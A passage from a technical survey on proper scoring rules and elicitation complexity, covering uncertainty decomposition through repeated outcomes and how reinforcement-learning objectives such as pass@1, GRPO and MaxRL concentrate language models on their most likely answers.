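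The variance is the lowest expected squared error, which is achieved by reporting the mean. Distributions with the same mean can have different variances, so one report is not enough to elicit the variance, and its complexity (the number of reported values needed) is 2. Similarly, the probability of the most likely label is the highest expected accuracy of a single guess, which is achieved by guessing that label, and its complexity is also 2. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a strictly proper loss for the label and its probability, a pair that resembles a model's answer and its confidence in that answer.

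Eliciting the entropy takes many more reports. The best answer under log loss is the whole distribution, so any reports that reveal the entropy must reveal the whole distribution. With n possible outcomes, this takes n − 1 reports, since the last probability follows from the others. For a continuous quantity, no finite number of reports is enough. On a question with ten possible answers, a designer can get the probability of the top answer with two reports but needs nine for the entropy. The sum of the squared probabilities also needs nine, although a score that uses two independent outcomes can elicit it directly.

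This theory applies to expected shortfall, a risk measure used in banking regulation. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, and it fails the mixture test. If the worst half of cases is used, a certain loss of 1 has an expected shortfall of 1. So does a gamble that loses 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise loses nothing, because it loses 2 in half of those cases and nothing in the other half. But an even mixture of the two has an expected shortfall of 1.25.

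Gneiting's finding that expected shortfall is not elicitable interested finance researchers because it left no obvious way to compare forecasts of expected shortfall. In 2016, Fissler and Ziegel proved that a score can elicit expected shortfall together with the quantile where the worst cases begin. Frongillo and Waggoner describe this result as good news for checking whether banks hold enough capital. Frongillo and Kash proved that eliciting expected shortfall requires at least two reports.

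Some properties of a distribution's shape need more reports. One example is the nth central moment, which is the average of (y − mean)ⁿ, so the variance is the second central moment. The number of reports needed to elicit the nth central moment was an open problem until October 2026, when Jia (2026), in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*, proved that it is exactly n for a broad range of distributions. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, needs three reports, and kurtosis, which is sensitive to extreme outcomes, needs four.

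For finitely many labels, the log score elicits the whole distribution, and every other property can be computed from it. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana, 2026) gives the usual classifier as an example. Training elicits the probabilities of all the labels, and the user then picks the label with the highest probability. Eliciting fewer values can still be an advantage, because researchers check calibration by grouping cases with similar reports, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of values reported for each case.

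Indirect elicitation often uses a weighted sum of scores, one for each report, with weights chosen by the designer. Like the choice of score, the weights matter when the model can't represent all the correct values. In most of the simulations in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025), the estimate of the target property moved steadily in one direction as a weight increased.

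### The mode of labels and the mode of a continuous quantity

With finitely many labels, accuracy elicits the mode, provided that every tied label counts as a mode. No score could avoid such ties. As probability shifts from all on label A to all on label B, the difference in expected score between reporting A and reporting B changes linearly from positive to negative, so it must be zero somewhere in between. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, use this argument to show that no score can elicit a property that jumps between two values and never allows a tie.

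Accuracy is also essentially the only score that elicits the most likely label. Suppose a distribution is almost even over A, B and C. If A is slightly ahead, reporting A must have a higher expected score than reporting B, and if B is slightly ahead, reporting B must have the higher one. Both distributions can be arbitrarily close to even, so the two reports must have equal expected scores when the distribution is exactly even. The same holds for an even distribution over A and B alone. Comparing the two even distributions shows that reports of A and B get the same score when the outcome is C. The score can therefore reward only an exact match, and the reward must be the same for every label to keep the expected scores equal.

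For a continuous quantity, the mode is the point where the probability density is highest. It passes the mixture test, since if two densities peak at the same point, any mixture of them peaks there too. Yet Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that no score elicits it, making the mode the first property known to pass the test without being elicitable.

Heinrich's proof uses densities with a tall, narrow peak that contains very little probability, so even a large sample may include no outcome near the peak. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved the same result for smooth densities with only one peak, which answers the objection that real distributions rarely look like the ones in Heinrich's proof.

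Their proof resembles the argument for labels, with intervals in place of sets of labels. A density that is almost flat over an interval can peak at either of two points in it, x₁ or x₂. Reporting x₁ and reporting x₂ must therefore have equal expected scores under the uniform distribution on every interval that contains both points. Comparing longer and shorter intervals shows that the two reports get the same score for outcomes outside the range from x₁ to x₂, and a further step shows the same for outcomes inside it. The argument for labels still allowed a reward for an exact match, but a continuous outcome has zero probability of matching the report exactly, so here that reward adds nothing to the expected score.

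Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that the mode of a continuous quantity has infinite complexity, so no finite number of reports is enough to compute it. If k reports were enough, they would have to determine the mode of a density made of many more than k separate bumps of nearly equal height. The k averages that identify the reports are weighted sums over the bumps. Because there are more weights than equations, the weights can change in a way that leaves all k reports the same. A large enough change of this kind makes a different bump the tallest, which moves the mode, so the mode can't be computed from the reports. The proof needs densities with many peaks, and Frongillo and Waggoner list the complexity for single-peaked densities as an open problem.

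A score can approximately elicit the mode by giving a point whenever the outcome falls within a small distance ε of the report. This elicits the midpoint of the modal interval, the interval of width 2ε that contains the most probability. For continuous densities, the midpoint approaches the mode as ε shrinks to zero, and in this sense the mode is "asymptotically elicitable".

The approximation can need a lot of data. Dearborn and Frongillo tested it on a density with a narrow peak near −2 and a broad one near 2, where the narrow peak is about 3% higher. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 10,000 outcomes and found the best midpoint for ε = 0.1. The midpoint was closer to the true mode, the narrow peak, than to the broad peak in only 447 trials, and smaller values of ε did slightly worse. On average, the interval around the true mode should contain about 408 outcomes and the one around the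 other peak about 399, but each count typically varies by about 20 by chance.

A language model chooses among finitely many texts, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it, and a reward for correct answers can pull it towards the mode. Sparse data can still be a problem, because the most likely long text may be so improbable that it never appears in a sample.

A single outcome also can't elicit properties of a distribution's extreme tail. Brehmer and Strokorb study measures of how heavy the tail is, meaning how slowly the probability of extreme outcomes declines. If a mixture contains even a one-in-a-million share of a heavy-tailed distribution, its tail is as heavy as that distribution's, but the small share hardly changes the expected score. They prove that these measures have infinite complexity under mild conditions. They also prove that even when the whole distribution is reported,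 a forecast with the wrong tail can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score under any proper scoring rule. A model's average score is therefore weak evidence of how well it forecasts extreme events.

The table sorts the properties that a model designer might want by what a single outcome per case can elicit.

| Property | Elicitable from one outcome? | Reports needed | How to elicit it |
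|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, or probability of an event | Directly | 1 | Squared error |
| Median or another quantile | Directly | 1 | Absolute error or pinball loss |
| Most likely of n labels | Directly, allowing for ties | 1 | Accuracy |
| Whole distribution over n labels | Directly | n − 1 | Log or Brier score |
| Probability of the most likely label | With an extra report | 2 | Also report the label |
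| Variance | With an extra report | 2 | Also report the mean |
| Distance between two quantiles | With an extra report | At most 2 | Report both quantiles and subtract |
| Expected shortfall | With an extra report | 2 | Also report the quantile |
| Skewness; kurtosis | With extra reports | 3; 4 | Report the means of y, y² and so on |
| Entropy over n labels | With extra reports | n − 1 | Report the whole distribution |
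| Mode of a continuous quantity | No | No finite number in general | Approximate it with a modal interval |
| Heaviness of the tail | No | No finite number | No score separates the values reliably |

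## Separating ignorance from randomness with repeated outcomes

A forecaster's honest report of a whole distribution does not show how well they know that distribution. Suppose a forecaster knows that one coin is fair but knows nothing about the bias of a second, so that every chance of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally likely for the second coin. The honest probability of heads is 1/2 for both. The uncertainty about the fair coin is entirely randomness, so no more information about the coin would improve the forecast. Part of the uncertainty about the second coin is ignorance, which a few hundred flips would mostly remove. Researchers call the randomness aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty.

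A second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions, can express the difference. For the fair coin, it puts all its weight on a 1/2 chance of heads. For the unknown coin, it spreads its weight evenly over every chance from 0 to 1.

Whether a forecast's uncertainty comes from ignorance or randomness affects what to do with the forecast. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates from an X-ray a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. A better model would give the same estimate if the scan is ambiguous, but could settle the question if the scan is clear and the first model failed to interpret it.

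### Why one outcome is not enough

Let P be the forecaster's second-order belief and Q the second-order distribution they report. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any score S(Q, y) that depends on one outcome y could make Q = P the best report. To find the expected score, draw a distribution p from P, then draw y from p. The score doesn't depend on p directly, so we can average over p first:

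expected score of Q = Σ p̄(y) · S(Q, y), where p̄(y) is the average of p(y) under P.

The expected score depends on the belief P only through its mean, p̄. The fair coin and the unknown coin have the same mean, so every report has the same expected score for both. A strictly proper score would have to make "certainly fair" the only best report for the fair coin and "could be anything" the only best report for the unknown coin, so no such score exists. This is the mixture argument that ruled out eliciting the variance, applied to distributions over distributions.

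The Brier score of Q's mean is still proper, but not strictly proper, because all reports with the same mean get the same score. Training on it therefore doesn't reward a model for getting the spread of Q right.

### Methods that this affects

Several popular methods train a network on data with one label per case to output a second-order distribution. Evidential networks and posterior networks, for example, output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined the losses these methods use.

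The basic loss is the average Brier or log loss of p when p is drawn from the reported Q. Both losses are convex, so this average is never lower than the loss at the mean of p. The model therefore does best by putting all of Q's weight on one distribution. After three heads in ten tosses, the best report is certainty that the chance of heads is exactly 0.3.

To prevent this, designers add a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving Q away from the uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues require, at minimum, that reported uncertainty shrink as tosses accumulate and that Q converge on the true distribution. They proved that the loss fails the first requirement if λ is too small and the second if λ is too large, although their proofs may not cover a range of values in between.

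They also simulated a fair coin and measured the spread of the best report on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (a uniform distribution). With λ = 0.00001, the spread was 0 after only ten tosses. With λ = 10, it was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses. The spread was almost the same for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, although 100,000 tosses determine that coin's bias more precisely. The reported uncertainty thus depended heavily on λ, which the designer chooses.

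The 2023 paper looks for a result that covers more than these particular losses. Its theorem for labels says that a score cannot be proper if it meets either of these conditions:

- The score is almost continuous in Q, and one report scores higher than another on an outcome exactly when its mean gives that outcome more probability.
- Some report Q′ scores higher on an outcome than a report Q whose mean gives that outcome more probability, and the average advantage of Q′ on the other outcomes is at least as large.

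With two outcomes, the second condition means that Q′ scores better than Q whichever outcome occurs, so nobody who believed Q would report it. Penalties that favour flat distributions can have this effect. The paper proves a similar theorem for numerical outcomes and shows that it applies to deep evidential regression, which predicts a number and its uncertainty.

The claim about the first condition is too strong, because with two outcomes the Brier score of Q's mean meets that condition and is proper, though not strictly proper. Bengs and colleagues also acknowledge that their conditions don't cover every score. The argument from the mean covers every score but rules out only strict propriety, which is enough to show that no loss computed from single labels can, by itself, make a model report its ignorance honestly.

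### What a second-order distribution could be true of

Bengs and colleagues concluded that learning a second-order distribution requires a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before seeing any data. Grading Q properly would take a sample of true probabilities, and they argue that no such sample can exist because each case has one fixed probability. The 2024 blog post *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty* makes the same objection, that we can't sample from a second-order distribution because it exists only in our minds.

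Someone who knows the true value can grade a forecaster's confidence directly. In an economics experiment, *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), subjects stated a percentage, then reported their confidence that it was within three percentage points of the actual value. True probabilities are rarely available outside the laboratory.

Another solution is available when a model handles many cases. Suppose the unknown coin comes from a bag that contains coins of every bias in equal numbers, and the model can't tell them apart. The second-order distribution then describes the contents of the bag, which is a fact about the world. Flipping each coin once reveals only the average bias, but flipping each coin more than once also gives some information about how much the biases vary.

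### Two flips of the same coin

If a coin's chance of heads is t, two flips match with probability t² + (1 − t)². This is 1/2 for the fair coin. For the unknown coin, the average over all t from 0 to 1 is 2/3, because many coins in the bag are strongly biased and tend to land the same way twice.

| Two flips | Fair coin | Unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 1/6 |
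| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a match | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Any strictly proper score for the pair of flips now distinguishes the unknown coin from the fair one. Under the log score, a forecaster who reports the honest pair distribution for the unknown coin expects a score of −1.33, while one who treats that coin as fair expects −1.39. Both flips must come from the same coin, because flips of two different coins from the bag match only half the time, just as two flips of a fair coin do.

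The idea came from work on combining forecasts. In *Elicitation for Aggregation* (2014), each forecaster has privately seen some samples, and the person who combines their predictions needs to know how much evidence is behind each one. Suppose two forecasters start out knowing nothing about a coin. One sees two flips and the other sees a thousand, half of them heads in each case, so both now give heads a 50% chance. The first forecaster should say there is a 60% chance that the next two flips will match, and the second should say about 50.05%. The person combining the forecasts can use this difference to tell who has seen more flips and give that forecaster more weight.

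*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) develops the general theory of scores that depend on several independent outcomes. One of its examples elicits the squared norm of a distribution, Σ p(y)², which is the chance that two independent outcomes match. A forecaster reports a number r, and the loss is (r − 1)² if the outcomes match and r² if they don't. This is squared error on a yes-or-no event, so one report is enough to elicit the probability of a match. With a single outcome per case, it would take n − 1 reports, where n is the number of possible outcomes.

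The variance also needs only one report, because ½(y₁ − y₂)² has the variance as its expected value. In the repair example, it averages 15.6, the variance found earlier. However, Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show that no score based on two outcomes directly elicits the fourth central moment.

When a model can't tell some cases apart, this score elicits the average variance within a case, which measures only the randomness. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the total variance of a flip is 1/4 for both coins. The variance within a coin is 1/4 for the fair coin but averages 1/6 over the coins in the bag. The remaining 1/12 is the variance of the biases, which measures the model's ignorance.

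### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues turned this into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024). Each training example has an input and two independent answers. The model predicts the first answer from the input, then the second from the input and the first answer, and is trained with the ordinary log score for the pair. Johnson and colleagues compare showing the model the first answer to letting a student peek at someone else's answer, which only helps a student who doesn't already know.

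After one flip lands heads, the best prediction of heads on the next flip stays at 1/2 for the fair coin and rises to 2/3 for the unknown coin. In general, let q(y) be the model's probability for an answer y, and q(y | y) its probability for y after it has received y as the other answer. The measure of ignorance is

V(y) = q(y) · (q(y | y) − q(y)).

For the unknown coin this is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, the variance of the biases in the bag.

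This works for any group of cases that the model doesn't distinguish, provided its pair predictions are calibrated. Calibration means that q(y) is the average of the true probability p(y) over the group, and that the probability of getting y twice, q(y) · q(y | y), is the average of p(y)². V(y) is therefore the average of p(y)² minus the square of the average of p(y), which is the variance of p(y) within the group. This variance is also the average squared error of q(y) as an estimate of p(y). Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a model reports the correct means and covariances of the true probabilities, these determine a calibrated pair prediction.

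V(y) also limits how often q(y) can be far from the true probability. When V(y) is at most 0.0005, q(y) is within 0.1 of the true probability in at least 95% of cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues show how to get valid limits even from a badly calibrated model, using a separate set of cases with two answers each. They note that one answer per case is generally not enough to tell how close a model is to the true distribution without assumptions about that distribution.

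Once trained, the model can estimate its confidence without a second true answer. It generates an answer y, computes its probability q(y), then computes the probability again with y supplied as the first of the pair, which gives q(y | y). The ratio q(y) / q(y | y) is its confidence in y. For a calibrated model, this ratio is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if q(y) equals the true probability. One minus the average confidence is an upper limit on the share of the model's answers that the true process would never produce.

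They tested this on a small language model that learned to make true statements about the digits of π. There are many ways to describe a digit, so a statement can have a low probability even when the model knows the digit. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, the probability of "That's an even number" rose from about 2.5% to 4.8% when the model received that statement first, which gives a confidence of 0.53. The probability of a statement that spelled out "seven" rose from about 0.2% to 2.4%, which gives a confidence of 0.09. These confidences are close to the chances that a random digit is even (0.5) or a seven (0.1).

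Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the theoretical limit. Filtering by this confidence kept more statements, with fewer errors, than filtering by probability or by how often the model repeated an answer. But the model wasn't perfectly calibrated. Some confidences were above 1, and a few malformed statements had values around 10,000.

The most direct test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. This let the researchers compare a model's probabilities with the actual distribution of human answers. They trained on two randomly chosen labels at a time, then compared each method's prediction of its own squared error with the actual error. In a harder version of the task, they added extra labels and scrambled the middle of each image. One of the methods, SNGP, is a network design that approximates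 a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of uncertainty.

| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
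| One network, treating all uncertainty as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The ensemble estimates ignorance from how much the predictions of its eight networks differ. The predictions differed no more on the harder task, although their error almost tripled, so the networks must have been making similar mistakes. The SNGP pair predictor estimated ignorance better than the ensemble and matched its 94.9% accuracy at predicting the main label.

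In a third test, a model imitated experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, ordinary imitation would sometimes have led the model across the patch. The confidence filter rejected the paths over the lake and kept the safe ones around it.

The π test used a language model with 19 million parameters and the lake test used one with 85 million, so these results don't show how well the method works for large language models. The method requires calibration over pairs of long texts, which is hard to achieve, and the extreme confidences in the π test show what can happen when calibration fails.

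A related test needs no special training. In *BayesBench* (2026), language models predict flips of a coin that the prompt describes as fair, describes as having an unknown bias, or doesn't describe at all. A model's first prediction should be 1/2 for both the fair coin and the one with unknown bias, so only the way its predictions change as it sees flips can show whether it treats the two differently.

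### More than two outcomes

Pairs of outcomes determine the mean and variance of the probabilities in a group, but not the full second-order distribution. Suppose a second bag has only two kinds of coin, in equal numbers, which land heads about 21% and 79% of the time. For both this bag and the bag with every bias, two flips of a coin match 2/3 of the time, and three flips all match half the time. The bags first differ at four flips, which all match 40% of the time for the bag with every bias and about 39% of the time for the bag with two kinds.

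Ahdritz and colleagues extended the pair method to k independent labels per case. A model is calibrated at order k if, among cases that get the same prediction, each set of k labels occurs as often as the model predicts. Order 1 is ordinary calibration, and order 2 corresponds to the pair method. For yes-or-no labels, a model calibrated at order k gives the first k moments of the true probability p among those cases, which are the averages of p, p², ..., pᵏ.

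As k grows, this approaches higher-order calibration, where the predicted second-order distribution matches the actual mix of true distributions in the group. With n possible labels, the remaining error is at most n/(2√k), so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 for yes-or-no labels takes 100 labels per case. For any fixed k, some second-order distributions share their first k moments, so k labels per case cannot distinguish them.

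Often the designer only needs to know how much of the uncertainty is randomness. For a yes-or-no question, one measure of uncertainty is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for certainty. The fair coin and the unknown coin both have a mean probability of 1/2, so the total uncertainty is 1 for each. The randomness is the average of 4p(1 − p) over the possible values of p, which is 1 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the unknown one. The remaining 1/3 for the unknown coin is ignorance. This measure involves only p and p², so two labels per case are enough to estimate it. Entropy involves a logarithm, and estimating it accurately can take many more labels per case.

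A designer can train on sets of k labels with a strictly proper score, or can adjust an existing model. To adjust a model, the designer groups cases that get similar predictions, samples cases from each group, and collects k labels for each sampled case. The observed collection of label sets then becomes the group's second-order prediction. The amount of data needed grows with the number of possible label sets. With ten possible labels, there are 55 sets of two and 92,378 sets of ten.

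Ahdritz and colleagues adjusted an image classifier in this way, using half of CIFAR-10H for calibration and half for testing. Its estimates of randomness became more accurate as k increased, and going beyond k = 2 clearly helped. The images for which its ignorance was greatest relative to randomness mostly showed objects that were closely cropped or at odd angles, which people could still identify easily. Those with the most randomness were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that people disagreed about. More training examples could help with the odd angles but not with pictures that everyone finds ambiguous.

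### When outcomes can be repeated

Repeated outcomes are available when several annotators can label the same item or scientists can rerun an experiment. They are also available when a small model learns to imitate a larger one, because the larger model can answer each prompt as many times as needed.

The repeats must be independent once the case is fixed. If a second annotator sees the first one's label and tends to copy it, the labels match too often, and the method counts the extra agreement as ignorance. Each repeat must also be an observation of the outcome that matters. A second doctor's reading of an X-ray helps to separate the model's ignorance from disagreement among doctors, which can itself be a training target, but it is not a second observation of whether the patient recovers.

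A particular election or a patient's illness has only one outcome. Over many elections, a proper score rewards a forecaster who can tell close races from safe ones. But if the forecaster says 50% for a whole group of races, one outcome per race can't show whether those races were truly even or whether better information would have revealed the winners.

A common substitute for repeated outcomes is to treat similar cases as repeats of one case. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues give an example where treating nearby data points as repeats estimates the variance much better than fitting the means of y and y² separately. This assumes that similar cases have similar probabilities. If two patients have identical records but differ in a gene that nobody tested, treating them as repeats counts ignorance about the gene as randomness.

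## Why rewarding correct answers trains a model to give the mode

Many mathematics and coding problems have answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning on such problems usually gives a response one point if its final answer is correct and nothing otherwise. This maximises pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@1 is the linear score from the first section, applied to the model's answer distribution, so it has the same flaw of rewarding a model for exaggerating the probability of its most likely answer.

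### Expected reward is linear

Let r(y) be the average reward for answer y, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The expected reward is Σ q(y) · r(y). Moving probability from one answer to a better one raises this sum by the amount moved times the difference in average reward, however much has already moved. The sum is therefore largest when all the probability is on the answer with the highest average reward. If several answers tie for highest, any split of the probability among them gives the same expected reward.

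Suppose the right answer is A in 70% of a group of problems and B in the other 30%, and a model can't tell the problems apart, so it has to use the same answer distribution for all of them. If it answers A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when it always answers A (q = 1).

The disadvantage of always answering A appears when the model gets several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With 16 attempts, a model that samples from the honest distribution solves 99.9% of these problems, while one that always answers A still solves 70%. Fan (2026) adds in *Beyond Sharpening* that the honest model keeps producing correct B answers, which training can reinforce if the model later learns to tell the two kinds of problem apart. A model that never answers B gets no reward on the B problems,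 so training has no correct B answers to reinforce.

The conflict exists only among problems that the model can't tell apart. If the model can distinguish a problem from the others, and that problem has one right answer, the true distribution and the policy with the highest reward both put probability 1 on that answer.

Training can also narrow the distribution when several answers are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse idealised gradient ascent on the expected reward. Let q(i) be the model's probability of answer i, and let a(i) be that answer's reward minus the model's average reward. The logarithm of the ratio q(i)/q(j) then changes at the rate q(i)a(i) − q(j)a(j). If two correct answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and the rest are wrong, a is 0.5 for both correct answers, and the rate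 is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The ratio therefore shifts towards the more common correct answer, though more slowly as the wrong answers disappear. Sinha and colleagues also tested GRPO, a common method that compares the rewards of a group of answers sampled for one prompt. On a grid with four equally rewarded regions, the trained model put most of its probability on one region.

### Splitting pass@1 into two parts

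Let y now be the correct answer. Halving the Brier score, 2q(y) − Σ q(a)², and adding back half the sum of squares gives Fan's identity:

pass@1 = q(y) = ½ · Brier score + ½ · Σ q(a)².

The sum of squares is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. It depends on the model's own distribution and not on which answer is correct, so it is a label-free term. For the group of problems above, the two parts are:

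| Answer distribution when p = (0.7, 0.3) | Half the Brier score | Label-free term | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | **0.29** | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | **0.50** | **0.70** |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Moving from the honest distribution to certainty loses 0.09 on the Brier part but gains 0.21 on the label-free term.

The reward for a single sampled answer splits in the same way, into a Brier part, r − q(a), and a label-free part, q(a). Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.15 and the most common wrong answer has 0.50. The label-free part gives the correct answer 0.15 and the wrong one 0.50, while the Brier part gives them 0.85 and −0.50. The totals are still 1 and 0, so training on this problem alone favours the correct answer. The wrong answer gains when the model treats the problem like others where the most common answer is right, and there are usually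 more problems of that kind. Across five models, Fan found that the correct answer was in the minority in only 4% to 22% of the maths problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

Any expression can be subtracted from pass@1 and added back, but this identity is meaningful because only one label-free term, up to a constant, leaves a strictly proper score when subtracted. Suppose X(q) is such a term. The expected value of q(y) − X(q), which is Σ p(a)q(a) − X(q), must be highest at q = p for every p. Shifting a little probability from answer b to answer a at that point must therefore leave the expected score unchanged to first order, so the slopes of X for a and b must differ by exactly p(a) − p(b). Only ½ Σ q(a)², plus a constant, has this property everywhere. If p = (0.625, 0.125, 0.25), subtracting half as much makes (0.875, 0, 0.125) the best report, which is too concentrated.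 Subtracting twice as much makes the best report about (0.48, 0.23, 0.29), which is too flat.

### GRPO, pass@k and MaxRL

GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which changes the objective. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that an idealised version of GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √s, where s = q(y) is the chance of a correct answer.

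Maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) aims for the log score. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the series

ln s = −[(1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 + (1 − s)³/3 + …].

Since (1 − s)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, maximising the log score means maximising a weighted sum of pass@k over every k. The ordinary reward includes only the first term. MaxRL includes more terms as the model samples more answers per problem. It needs only a small change to the code, which is to divide by the number of correct answers in the group instead of the size of the group.

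Fan extends the split to every objective that is an increasing function f of the probability of the correct answer. Let F be a function with slope f, and apply the construction from the second section to the convex function Σ F(q(a)). This gives a strictly proper score, and what remains of the objective is

Σ [q(a) · f(q(a)) − F(q(a))],

which is label-free. Its slope, q(a) · f′(q(a)), is the label-free reward for giving answer a. An objective concentrates the distribution where this reward grows with the answer's probability and flattens it where the reward shrinks. The honest distribution is the optimum for every p only if the reward is constant. With three or more answers, that leaves the log score, which is also the result from the second section about scores that depend only on the outcome's probability.

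| Objective | f(s) | Label-free reward | Best report for p = (0.625, 0.125, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | s | q | (1, 0, 0) |
| GRPO, idealised | 2 arcsin √s | √(q/(1 − q)) | (1, 0, 0) |
| MaxRL, groups of 8 | first 7 terms of ln s | 1 − (1 − q)⁷ | (0.73, 0.01, 0.26) |
| pass@4 | 1 − (1 − s)⁴ | 4q(1 − q)³ | (0.51, 0.16, 0.33) |
| Log score | ln s | 1 | (0.625, 0.125, 0.25) |

GRPO's best report can leave some probability on answers other than the mode. For p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), it is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which still doubles the probability of the most likely answer.

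Pass@4 leads a model to report a flatter distribution than the true one, because extra probability adds little to an answer that four attempts will probably produce anyway. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that objectives over k attempts narrow a model's answers less than pass@1 does, and says the mechanism is poorly understood. Fan's split suggests an explanation, because the label-free reward for pass@k stops growing once an answer's probability passes 1/k.

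MaxRL drops answers rarer than a threshold, which is at most 1/(G − 1) for groups of size G. In one of Fan's examples, the three rarest answers are right 8%, 5% and 2% of the time. With groups of 8, the best report gives each of them about 0.03% or less. With groups of 64, it gives them 8.1%, 4.9% and 0.8%.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain reward. They point out that if the model can represent any policy, every increasing f has the same optimum, which is to answer every question correctly. This argument holds only if the model can treat each question separately. When it can't, the choice of f changes the optimum, as the table shows.

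The choice of objective also seems to matter in practice. Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. On four benchmarks, GRPO reduced pass@k at large k. MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO model in seven of eight comparisons, with similar or better pass@1. Both methods used 16 samples per problem and the same number of training steps, so the objective probably caused much of the difference.

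### Which errors GRPO removed in one model

Fan sorted a model's errors into four kinds to measure what GRPO changes. The model was the small, open Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each of the 150 training steps used eight answers to each of 32 maths problems. Fan tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with 16 samples per problem. The sorting uses the sampling temperature. Lowering this setting makes a model favour its likelier tokens more strongly.

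| Share of single answers that are wrong at temperature 1.0 | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by lowering the temperature to 0.6 | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Removed by a majority vote over 16 answers | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Correct answer appears among the 16 but loses the vote | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| None of the 16 answers is correct | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total | 61.2% | 48.6% |

Training improved accuracy only by removing errors that a lower temperature or a majority vote would also have removed, and neither method requires knowing the correct answer. On five test sets, the trained model's accuracy at temperature 0.6 was within 1.4 points of the accuracy the original model reached by always choosing its most likely token.

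Fan concludes that GRPO strengthens the most common answer even when it is wrong. The rise from 15.6% to 16.8% is weak evidence for that, since it amounts to about six problems in a single short run. It is better evidence that GRPO failed to reduce these errors. On a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%, which is consistent with Fan's conclusion. The next section covers Fan's proposed training method, which removes the label-free term.

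### Does this training only concentrate existing answers?

Researchers call this kind of concentration "sharpening", and they disagree about how much of reinforcement learning's benefit it explains. The usual test compares pass@k before and after training. If training only makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, pass@1 should rise but pass@k at large k should not.

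Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern on several maths benchmarks. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly concluded that the current recipe mainly preserves, rather than expands, the range of solutions a base model can reach.

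In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw the same convergence but found that sharpening explained only part of the gain. On 120 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, GRPO raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The researchers then sharpened the base model without training it, by sampling responses roughly in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This gave no consistent improvement on AIME, and on the easier MATH-500 it recovered only 18% of the gain from GRPO.

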